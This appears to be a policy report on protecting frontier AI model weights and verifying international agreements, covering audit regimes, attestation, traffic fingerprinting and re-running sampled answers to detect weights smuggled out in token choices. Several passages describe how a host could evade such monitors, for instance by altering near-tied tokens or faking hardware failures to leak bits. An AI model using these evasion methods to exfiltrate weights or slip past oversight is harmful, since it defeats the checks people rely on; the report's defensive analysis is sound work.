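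The example fines start at $100,000 for gaps in documents. A critical failure would cost $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day until the company fixed it. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 per cent. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days, and then only suspension would add pressure.

Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American agencies. The cost is easier to defend because a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But the scheme wouldn't cover developers that don't want federal business, and strict rules might drive others away from it.

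An industry consortium would understand the technology and could write workable rules, but its members would be judging one another. Mitch and colleagues found that existing industry schemes, including those for power grids and payment cards, still relied on powers authorised by government. An AI consortium would have no such powers, so it could penalise members mainly by embarrassing them.

Under self-regulation, each company chooses its own security practices, while the government offers technical standards, threat intelligence, staff vetting and penetration testing. This approach costs developers the least and can still improve security at companies that accept the help. However, it produces no certificate for another country to recognise.

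RAND's comparison is based on expert ratings, not measured costs or results. The Pentagon's experience with defence contractors suggests that the costs can be serious for small firms. Frontier developers can afford far more, and there are few of them, so a regulator could examine each one closely. An allied government would probably find the enforced scheme most convincing. A government that distrusted Washington might prefer independent auditors if it had some say in choosing them.

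### Audit provisions in force in 2026

The most important change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. The Future of Life Institute lists these powers, which apply whether or not a provider has signed the code.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each covered model, describing their defences and the attackers they plan for. They generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. They must also file an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights.

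The code leaves developers room to limit outside audits. Signatories agree to regular independent security reviews "as appropriate", to fill gaps in their own expertise. A developer that considers its own security team good enough could argue that it needs few outside reviews. Developers give any available review reports to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. They may also redact their model reports where national security law requires, so an American company could lawfully withhold a classified detail from the AI Office.

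A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors. It doesn't require an outside audit of that security. In July, the Pentagon suspended its planned independent assessments of contractors. A foreign government can therefore read more about American developers' security than it could a year ago, but it still has few independent assessments to rely on.

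### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments have solved part of this problem before. In the 1990s, a company selling a firewall in several countries could face a separate security evaluation in each, so agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States developed shared rules, the Common Criteria. In 1998 they agreed to accept one another's certificates. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement now has around 30 member countries, not including China.

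A certificate passes through these stages:

1. Experts write a protection profile, which lists the threats and security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall. Where no suitable profile exists, the manufacturer can write its own list of claims.
2. The manufacturer pays a laboratory to test one version of the product. A national authority has licensed the laboratory, and an accreditation body has checked its competence.
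3. The laboratory follows a common method and reports to the national authority.
4. The authority reviews the work and issues a certificate, along with a public report.
5. Other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

Members also periodically inspect one another's certification schemes, because one careless authority would reduce trust in every member's certificates. A country can join without running its own scheme. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members.

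Members recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates only up to a set level. The criteria grade the depth of an evaluation from 1 to 7, and members originally accepted certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have accepted them only up to level 2, unless the product meets a profile that members developed together. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluators' skill and on access to the manufacturer's designs, so countries are less willing to trust a foreign result. A smaller group of European countries has accepted higher levels for products such as smart cards. Members can also decline to recognise a certificate where national security is at stake.

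Certified products have also had serious flaws. In 2017, researchers found that security chips made by Infineon, a German company, produced weak encryption keys. Some of the affected products had certificates well above the general ceiling. Estonia had to suspend the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards. The flaw was in a mathematical shortcut that the evaluators' extensive tests didn't expose.

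The assumptions behind a certificate also limit what it covers. If a profile assumes that guards protect the building, a processor can pass even though someone could extract its keys by putting a cheap circuit board in a memory slot. A buyer who reads only the certificate's cover page may not learn about that assumption.

### Certifying a model that changes every week

Shared requirements, licensed laboratories and peer inspection would all suit AI services, but certifying one fixed version would not. If an evaluation took nine months and the developer updated the model weekly, the certificate would cover a version about 39 updates old when it was issued.

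Certification should cover the safeguards that protect the weights, not the weights themselves. A vault, a key server and a two-person rule work the same way for any set of weights, so a developer can replace the model every week without changing these safeguards. But new weights can weaken the model's resistance to prompt injection or its refusal of dangerous requests, so a certificate for the safeguards shouldn't cover the model's behaviour.

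Assessors would then respond to the kind of change:

| Change | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, with the same software and machines | The model's abilities and safeguards may differ | The developer repeats its tests of the model and notifies the authority |
| A new version of the program that handles decrypted weights | A bug could expose them | An assessor tests the changed part before it goes into service |
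| A new type of chip, key server or data centre | Earlier assumptions may be wrong | An assessor examines the new arrangement in full |
| A large rise in the model's abilities | Stronger attackers may want it | The developer raises its security goal, and an assessor tests against that |

Existing documents support parts of this approach. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, though it doesn't define "major". The EU code is more helpful because it lists changes that may require a new report, including further training, access to extra tools and more computing power for each answer. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

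Between visits, the assessor could collect evidence automatically. Servers could send daily attestation reports showing that they were running approved software. These reports would reveal an unapproved program within a day, but not a flaw in the approved one. The key server could also report any release of the key without two approvals. Government buyers already know this approach from FedRAMP, which combines periodic assessment with continuous monitoring.

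### What an agreement on AI would need

Countries would first have to agree on what a certificate covers. Each certificate should name the assets, attackers and data centres, because one that assumes criminal attackers gives little assurance against a foreign intelligence service. A realistic first agreement would probably cover only attacks by criminals and insiders, because defences against states depend on intelligence that even allies don't always share. Common Criteria recognition stops at level 2 for much the same reason.

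Finding competent assessors may be harder than writing the rules. Assessors need to understand accelerators and key servers as well as ordinary networks, and developers compete to hire the same people. The members could test laboratories by giving each one the same practice system with, say, 20 deliberate faults. A laboratory that found only 12 wouldn't get a licence. Developers would presumably pay for their own assessments, as manufacturers do under the Common Criteria, so the authority should rotate laboratories or assign them itself to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one.

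The assessors would quickly become targets, because a full report on a developer's defences would show attackers how to get past them. The detailed evidence could stay on the developer's premises, where assessors from the home country would examine it. Foreign authorities would receive the test method, the scope, the result and a general description of unresolved weaknesses. Allies can probably accept this summary on trust, but rivals would want ways to check the result themselves.

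An agreement also needs a deadline for re-assessment after each kind of change, and an expiry date for each assessment in case a developer fails to report a change. Without common deadlines, a company could have its updates assessed in whichever country allowed the longest delay.

Finally, there must be a quick way to withdraw a certificate. The authority that issued it could suspend it as soon as it had credible evidence of a serious fault, tell the other members within a day, and give the developer a fixed period to repair it. RAND's enforced scheme uses 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. Any member should be able to request a suspension, and a panel from other countries should settle disputes, because the home government may be reluctant to embarrass its own leading company. Each certificate should also list the chips and key software it relies on, so that if researchers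 break the security of a widely used processor, the authorities can find every affected service the same day.

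## Checking another country's security without learning its secrets

An inspector from a rival country would want proof that nobody can copy a developer's weights, and that the servers run the model the host country has declared. The host has to hide the weights and its users' prompts. It also has to hide the details of its defences, because an inspector who learned how the alarms work could tell people planning a theft.

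In principle, cryptography can satisfy both sides. A zero-knowledge proof lets a computer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. This is far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove that a single token from a small model, with 7 billion parameters, was computed correctly. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months. Researchers therefore combine other methods, each of which reveals a little information or requires some trust.

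### Two kinds of proof

Proof of security concerns the building, the machines and the staff, including whether one person acting alone can reach the weights and how much data can leave in a day. Proof of use concerns the model, for example whether an answer came from the declared version with the declared filter switched on. Neither implies the other. A host could guard its weights perfectly and use them to plan cyberattacks, or it could serve the declared model from machines where any employee could copy the weights.

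| Method | What the host provides | What the inspector learns | Readiness | How the host could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Access to declared buildings, equipment and staff | Whether security measures exist and work that day | Possible now | Relax the measures after the visit, or use another site |
| Attestation | Signed reports from its chips | Which software and model the chips are running | Available, but doubtful against states | Extract a chip's signing key and forge reports |
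| Sealed enclosures | Chips in cases that react to tampering | Whether anyone has opened a case | Designs | Get past the seal, or use unsealed chips |
| Traffic monitoring | Hashes of the data that enters and leaves | Whether records produced later are genuine | A design that nobody has built | Use a hidden connection, or hide data in ordinary answers |
| Re-running requests | Logged requests and answers, and the model, on a machine both sides trust | Whether sampled answers fit the declared model | Tested on fairly small models | Leave requests out of the log, or stay within the tolerance |

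Inspection and sealed enclosures mainly support proof of security, while re-running requests mainly supports proof of use. Attestation and traffic monitoring can support both.

### On-site inspection and its precedents

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors at a declared data centre could check the chips' serial numbers and activity logs, confirm that only approved chip models are in use, and verify the required security measures. Some security measures are easy to see. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest level on RAND's security scale, calls for entrances that stop one person from following another in, and for shielded racks around the machines that hold weights. An inspector can test the entrance by walking through it. The standard also allows only signed code to run on those machines, which an inspector cannot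 confirm by looking at them.

Inspectors can test some invisible security measures without learning secrets. Suppose an agreement caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. The host could replace the weights with a file of random numbers and let the inspector try to send the whole file out. A counter that both sides have examined would show only whether more than 10 gigabytes got through. The inspector would learn whether the cap held but not the host's actual limit, which might be 4 gigabytes. The test covers only the one route out that was tested, on that day, so the agreement would also need visits at short notice.

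Arms control offers precedents for this kind of restricted access. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, and the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers such inspections a suggestive precedent for data centres, because they were few, highly structured and focused on counting particular hardware. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency also worked on instruments that measured nuclear material in a closed container and showed only a red or green light.

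Arms control inspections are a better model for checking chips than for checking weights. Inspectors can discover that a missile is missing by counting, but they can't detect a copied model that way because the original stays in place. Inspections also need the host's continuing consent. Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

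### Trusted chips and sealed cases

A chip's signed report about its software can replace some inspection visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using such reports to show that the model in service is the one that outside experts tested. The chip computes a hash of the weights and code during the test and again while the model is in service, and the inspector compares the two hashes without seeing the model. They estimate this would take one to four years to develop, and are unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough.

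Both countries have to trust the chip, and each has a reason not to. If an American company designed it, a Chinese host may fear a hidden function that leaks data to the US government. An American inspector may fear that the host, with physical access to the chip and a state's resources, will extract the signing key, as researchers have done through the memory slots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state, and would use location tracking by chips only as supplementary evidence.

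A sealed case is meant to protect against physical attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a case with a second processor that can observe everything going in and out. If a sensor detects tampering with the case, the device erases all secrets inside, including the key that signs reports. The device can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

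A simpler case only shows that someone has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this useful where inspectors can visit and don't need to prevent misuse immediately. If inspectors come every 90 days and find a broken seal, the host may have used the chip unsupervised for three months. Either kind of case also has to let out a lot of heat, which makes it harder to seal than the small security devices that banks use. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

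### Recording traffic without reading it

An inspector can also monitor the cables instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre must pass. The gateway sends the inspector a hash of the data, and the host keeps the original. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the host to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The host can't substitute more innocent data, because the hash wouldn't match.

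The gateway also has to stop the host from hiding messages in the headers or timing of network packets. Each packet has header fields that software can fill almost freely, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing these numbers alone, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could encode a message.

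Passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the light signal, so neither has to trust the gateway's processors. The host can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the host hasn't altered them.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, although they cite existing equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Some leaks would remain. In a cluster of 200,000 chips with about 96 hardware failures a day, a host could fake the failures and encode roughly 13 bits in where each answer breaks off. That is about a kilobit a day, enough for a short message but far too little to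 copy a model's weights. The scheme also fails completely if data can leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that requires no access to the data or code. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the much larger exchanges needed to train one model across many groups. It would also slow the theft of weights.

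### Re-running a sample of answers

Hashes show that a record is genuine, but not that the declared model produced it. To establish that, a trusted machine can repeat some of the work:

1. The host logs each request with its answer, the model version, the settings and the random seed, and gives the inspector a hash of the record.
2. The inspector later chooses some records at random.
3. The host sends them to an isolated machine that holds the declared model. Both sides have examined this machine, and neither can take data out of it.
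4. The machine calculates which tokens the model should have produced and compares them with the logged answer.
5. The inspector receives only the result.

A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance, so many different answers to the same prompt would be plausible. But the chance comes from a program that always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed. Fixing the seed is essential because it leaves the host almost no freedom to choose among those answers.

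Checking an answer is also typically three to five times as efficient as generating it, because the trusted machine can process the finished text in a single pass, while the server had to generate it one token at a time.

An AI model can give different outputs for identical inputs because computers round numbers during calculations, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips keep more digits but still round, and the order of their additions can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of other customers' requests in the same batch.

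These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always picked its highest-scoring token, and still produced 80 different answers. The trusted machine therefore takes the host's text up to each position as given and checks only the next token, rather than writing its own answer.

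**How to set the tolerance.** For each possible token, the machine adds the model's score, *s*, to a random number from the seed, *g*, multiplied by the temperature setting, *T*. The token with the highest total should win. If the host returned a different token, the machine measures the gap:

gap = (*s* + *Tg*) for the expected token − (*s* + *Tg*) for the returned token

If the totals are 7.42 and 7.41, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If they are 7.42 and 5.10, the gap of 2.32 suggests a different model or deliberate interference. To set a threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the declared model honestly on trusted equipment and recorded the gaps. They then averaged the gaps over batches of tokens and looked for averages that honest servers would rarely produce.

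They tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When a server secretly used a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight, the test distinguished the two versions almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took several thousand tokens.

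The results were weaker when one tolerance had to cover different kinds of legitimate equipment. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the differences between two generations of Nvidia chips were enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A host that wanted to cheat could therefore insist on declaring a wide mixture of chips and software to get a looser tolerance. An agreement should require a separate tolerance for each combination of chip and software.

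Another solution is to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens quickly, recalculates them in a fixed order and releases them only if they match. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a large production model's outputs repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If both machines used the same chips and software, the tolerance could be close to zero.

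Re-running reduces users' privacy, because the host must keep their prompts for as long as the agreement requires. Apple promises that its private cloud service deletes a user's data after answering, so nobody could check that service this way. The trusted machine is also a problem, since it holds both the prompts and the weights. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

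### How many answers to check

If a fraction *f* of answers is false and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

If 0.1 per cent of answers are false, each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them, and the chance that 3,000 checks all miss them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the host, whether the service produced a million answers or a billion.

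The formula assumes that the log is complete, because the inspector can't select an answer the host never recorded. The gateway's hashes are meant to expose such omissions. The inspector's selection must also be random and stay secret until the host has committed to its records. If the host knew that the inspector only checked answers from weekdays, it could cheat on weekends.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false answer. If a check detects only a fraction *d* of false answers, *f* becomes *f* × *d*. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), a tenth of the answers are false, but a check detects a false answer only 1 per cent of the time. The product is again 0.1 per cent, so the inspector still needs about 3,000 checks.

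| Share of answers that are false | Chance that a check recognises a false answer | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 100% | 3 million |

A sample will still almost certainly miss a single forbidden message among a million answers. False alarms can also outnumber real cases, as in the search for distillers. If the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 false alarms and only about three answers that are actually false.

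### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Someone who controls a server can smuggle weights out in a model's responses by choosing between equally natural words, for example "quick" for a 0 and "fast" for a 1. Readers wouldn't notice, but re-running the model with the same seed can reveal the code, because the seed determines which word the model should have produced.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* measures how much information a thief could still send this way. Its experiments used 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, the researchers counted the alternatives their test would accept, which sets an upper limit on the hidden information. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this limit was less than 0.5 per cent of what the text could otherwise carry. In their example, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

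The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the main text. The difference matters because the test examines every token. An honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the rate is 0.01 per cent, and will almost certainly trigger one if it is 1 per cent.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. Flagging every mismatch would therefore cause many false alarms. They built a monitor that combines weak evidence from many answers. Its score starts at 1, rises when wide gaps appear more often than they do on honest servers, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. An honest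 server has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set it up.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models against two kinds of thief. One kind didn't know the seed, and the monitor caught it every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An alarm based on the earlier paper's token test missed this thief completely and went off for every honest server. This comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier paper didn't specify how to combine results over time, so the researchers chose the rule themselves.

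The other thief knew the seed and changed a token only when two candidates were almost tied. On one model with 32 billion parameters, the monitor detected this thief in every trial at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another model with 30 billion parameters, it never detected the thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. This thief is the more realistic one between states, because a host that wants to move its own model to a secret site usually controls the seed.

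The danger from such a slow leak depends on the size of the service. At 0.030 bits per token, a service that produces a billion tokens a day would take roughly 700 years to leak a one-terabyte model. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the thief controlled every answer, that cluster could leak the model in about eight days. Small secrets are at risk in either case. The 32-byte key that decrypts a stored model is only 256 bits long and would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens.

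### Why monitoring depends on a few secure sites

Scher and Thiergart base their argument about monitoring on the fact that even perfect checks at one data centre reveal nothing about copies of the model elsewhere. To verify any claim about how a model is used, such as that nobody uses it to design weapons, inspectors must know about every running copy and confirm that the agreed oversight applies to each. Finding every copy after the weights have spread would be extremely difficult, so Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop insiders, including the developer itself, from taking a copy out.

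Inspectors therefore can't verify how a model is used unless they can also verify that its weights are secure. If someone can copy the weights out unnoticed, a clean result from 3,000 re-run answers shows only that the declared copy was used as agreed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies a similar gap. Companies could fairly easily add a new forbidden use to their existing filters, but it would be very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the filters cover everything.

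Scher and Thiergart also consider alternatives. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could use them, but those chips might not be secure enough. It could run one essential layer of the model in a monitored centre and the rest anywhere, but only if others couldn't reproduce that layer. Putting sealed enclosures on nearly all the world's AI chips would also work, but would be much harder than guarding a few buildings.

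The argument is sound for a closed model, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. Even for a closed model, an inspector who arrives a year after release may find excellent security but can't know whether someone copied the weights before then. Monitoring would therefore have to begin while the host is training a new model.

### Hidden data centres, compromised chips and insiders

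*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws partly on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each full layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the system still works if one fails. The paper acknowledges that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attack. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of their methods were years from ready, but they argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology.

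**Hidden data centres** are the hardest test for both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A data centre with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The satellite estimate comes from a single study, whose program found every site above 10 megawatts but missed every smaller one.

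Those figures assume that nobody is deliberately hiding chips. If someone is, the paper can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public records can link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and the paper estimates that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further research.

Serving a model takes far less equipment than training one. The two-terabyte model from the start of this report would fit on eleven chips, which no satellite could find. A small hidden site couldn't serve millions of users, but it could support a team of hackers. Baker and colleagues limit their study to operations that use thousands of chips for months, so it doesn't cover one stolen copy on a few racks. This strengthens Scher and Thiergart's case for stopping the weights from leaving, since nobody is likely to find them afterwards.

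**Compromised chips** do less damage to Baker and colleagues' scheme, because its network taps and power meters don't rely on the AI chips to report accurately. These devices need protection too, and a fault that both countries overlooked could affect several layers at once. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on inspectors with physical access, who can count chips and guard exits even if the chips' own reports are worthless. But inspectors would have much more trouble establishing which model was running.

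**Insiders** are the main weakness of keeping weights at a few secure sites. Ordinary security protects a developer from dishonest employees, but here the dishonest party may be the developer or its government, which hires the guards and controls the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest international collaboration on security, but foreign staff who help guard the weights would inevitably learn something about the defences. As a compromise, the host could control the inside of the site while foreign inspectors watched the exits and searched everyone who left, though they might still miss a memory card.

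People are also the best source of evidence about a secret copy. Scher and Thiergart judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The sampling formula shows roughly how much the number of people matters. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only ten people know, which is easily enough to run a copy of a model on eleven chips, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

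## What rival states could share: the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement on AI that inspectors could verify, and they may never have one. They could still exchange advice on protecting models from theft, which requires less trust than inspection because each government decides what to share.

### Why a country might help a rival guard its models

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers, and keeps it on its own servers. A criminal group, or a third state with capable hackers but no frontier developer of its own, could copy the weights and attack American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones. Americans would then suffer from a Chinese company's poor security, and people in China are equally exposed to security mistakes by developers in California.

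One country can't solve this alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the United States and China each have five developers, each with a dangerous model and a 2 per cent chance a year of losing it to such thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18 per cent. If only the American developers halve their risk, it falls to 14 per cent. If all ten do, it falls below 10 per cent. The benefit of acting alone is probably smaller than this suggests, because thieves who find American servers well guarded can turn to Chinese ones.

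The argument applies only to models whose weights are secret. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so nobody needs to steal those, but they may stop publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), by Lee and Hedlin, describes an emerging framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that sorts models into three zones. Green models are safe to publish in full. Yellow models call for a staged release, access for approved researchers or hosting through an API while evaluators study the weights. Developers halt the release of a red model until it has been reviewed. A company that puts a model in the yellow or red zone has weights worth stealing, perhaps for the first time.

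### What sharing could cost

The objection that matters most to intelligence agencies, though it is rarely made in public, is that better security in a rival's laboratories makes them harder to spy on. The NSA, for example, both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. If Chinese developers adopted two-person control and tight limits on outgoing data, Washington would learn less about what their unreleased models can do, and might assume the worst and act on that. China's intelligence services would likewise learn less if American laboratories adopted these measures. Outsiders don't know how much access either side has now, so they can't judge how much it would lose.

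A country that gives advice reveals something about its own defences. An American engineer who explains how to spot weights hidden in ordinary answers is describing what American servers check for. Questions can be revealing too, because if a delegation keeps asking about backups, its hosts may conclude that its own country's backups are weak.

Commercial rivalry also discourages sharing, because good security helps a company keep any lead it has. The US government accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models through their APIs, and few members of Congress would want to justify the government helping those companies protect the resulting models.

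Supporters of sharing reply that it can be limited to general methods. RAND's list of measures and the NSA's deployment sheet are already public, so an American who discusses them with a Chinese counterpart discloses nothing new. This answers the worry about disclosure fairly well, but it also makes the talks look less useful, since any Chinese engineer can download both documents. The useful material is more specific than public principles but does not reveal how a live system is configured. It includes ways to test a control, accounts of measures that failed in practice, and a common vocabulary for describing a breach.

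The reply doesn't address the loss of intelligence access. A general method that keeps criminals out also makes spying harder. RAND's security levels offer a partial solution, because SL3 measures should stop criminal syndicates, while leading intelligence services could still get past them. Two governments could share advice up to that level and keep the rest to themselves. But a third state with a good intelligence service could get past SL3 too.

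### Which kinds of cooperation carry the least risk

The fullest treatment of these trade-offs is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They use "cooperation" for two different things: coordination, where countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, and collaboration, where they do the work together. They then identify four risks:

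- **Advancing the whole field.** Safety research can make models more capable, and a country may not want that ability to spread.
- **Helping the rival more.** A leading country may teach its competitor more than it learns.
- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how badly AI could damage a power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid works.
- **Creating an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

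The paper applies these risks to four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A way to confirm how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or one side plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | States steer the text to favour their own companies | Less challenging |
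| Infrastructure | A shared research cluster | Either side could misuse the computing or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance also help to improve it | More challenging |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something one side has already claimed, so it need not uncover anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

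Protocols are suitable for sharing because they record what all the parties already know, so there is little left to leak. The risk is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to their own advantage, although the paper describes Chinese misuse of the process as more the exception than the rule.

The ranking is informed opinion, based on ideas from game theory, historical examples and the authors' contacts with AI experts. They didn't test it in an exercise with real negotiators or set out to measure the benefits of each area. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so officials in Beijing might rank the areas differently. The list of risks, which the authors don't claim is complete, omits the loss of intelligence access. This omission matters a great deal for advice on protecting weights but little for a joint definition of an incident.

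### A common standard for securing weights

On protocols, the paper proposes standards for securing model weights. Each developer would keep its own measures confidential, but the countries would work together on cryptographic methods suited to very large files, ways for a third party to confirm that protections exist without seeing the weights, and a common interface for hardware security modules that protect models.

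Cooperation between the United States and China on securing model weights could follow the example of international work on cryptography. An ISO standard sets requirements for devices that hold cryptographic keys, and countries that use it still build their own devices. A standard for protecting model weights could likewise require that no single person can obtain the decryption key, and let each company decide how to enforce this. Bucknall and colleagues propose sharing only high-level protocols and structuring the work so that it doesn't reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

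Some of their technical examples are less promising than the general idea. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for large models. Hardware security modules hold only keys, so a standard interface for them wouldn't protect the decrypted weights of a running model.

A bigger difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. A standard that only required developers to protect weights "appropriately" would be safe to negotiate but nearly useless. One that specified how to detect a thief hiding data in a model's answers would help both developers and thieves. The test for two-person control described earlier falls in between. An assessor would learn from it exactly what to try, while a thief would learn only that he needs an accomplice. That test would be a reasonable place for the two countries to start.

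### The precedent of locks on nuclear weapons

Rival states have shared security technology before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These are coded locks built into nuclear weapons. A weapon won't arm until someone enters a code kept elsewhere, so a rogue officer or a thief who has only the weapon can't set it off. Both countries had an interest in preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

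The paper covers this episode in one paragraph, based on a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. At least some of the sharing was public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Telling a rival that a lock exists reveals much less than handing over drawings, and "basic designs" could refer to many levels of detail between the two. The paper doesn't discuss whether Soviet engineers used what they learned. The precedent is therefore better evidence that a government was willing to help a rival in this way than that the help made anyone safer.

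The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A nuclear weapon stays locked for almost its entire life, but a model's weights stay decrypted while it is in service, and an intruder who reaches them can steal a working copy. The nearest equivalent to a PAL is a key server that releases a model's decryption key only after two approvals, but this protects only the stored file.

A PAL is also a single device, whereas protecting model weights takes chips, key servers, network limits, guards and staff vetting, and anyone who explains how these fit together reveals their own defences. The Soviet government owned all its warheads and could order a lock for each one. Companies own the leading AI models, so a government that received good advice would have to persuade or compel them to follow it.

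Finally, Washington has much more to lose by sharing protections with a rival now than it did in 1962. A lock on a Soviet warhead probably deprived American intelligence of very little, and it didn't make the warhead more powerful. Strong protection for a Chinese model would shut out American spies and protect a commercial asset.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

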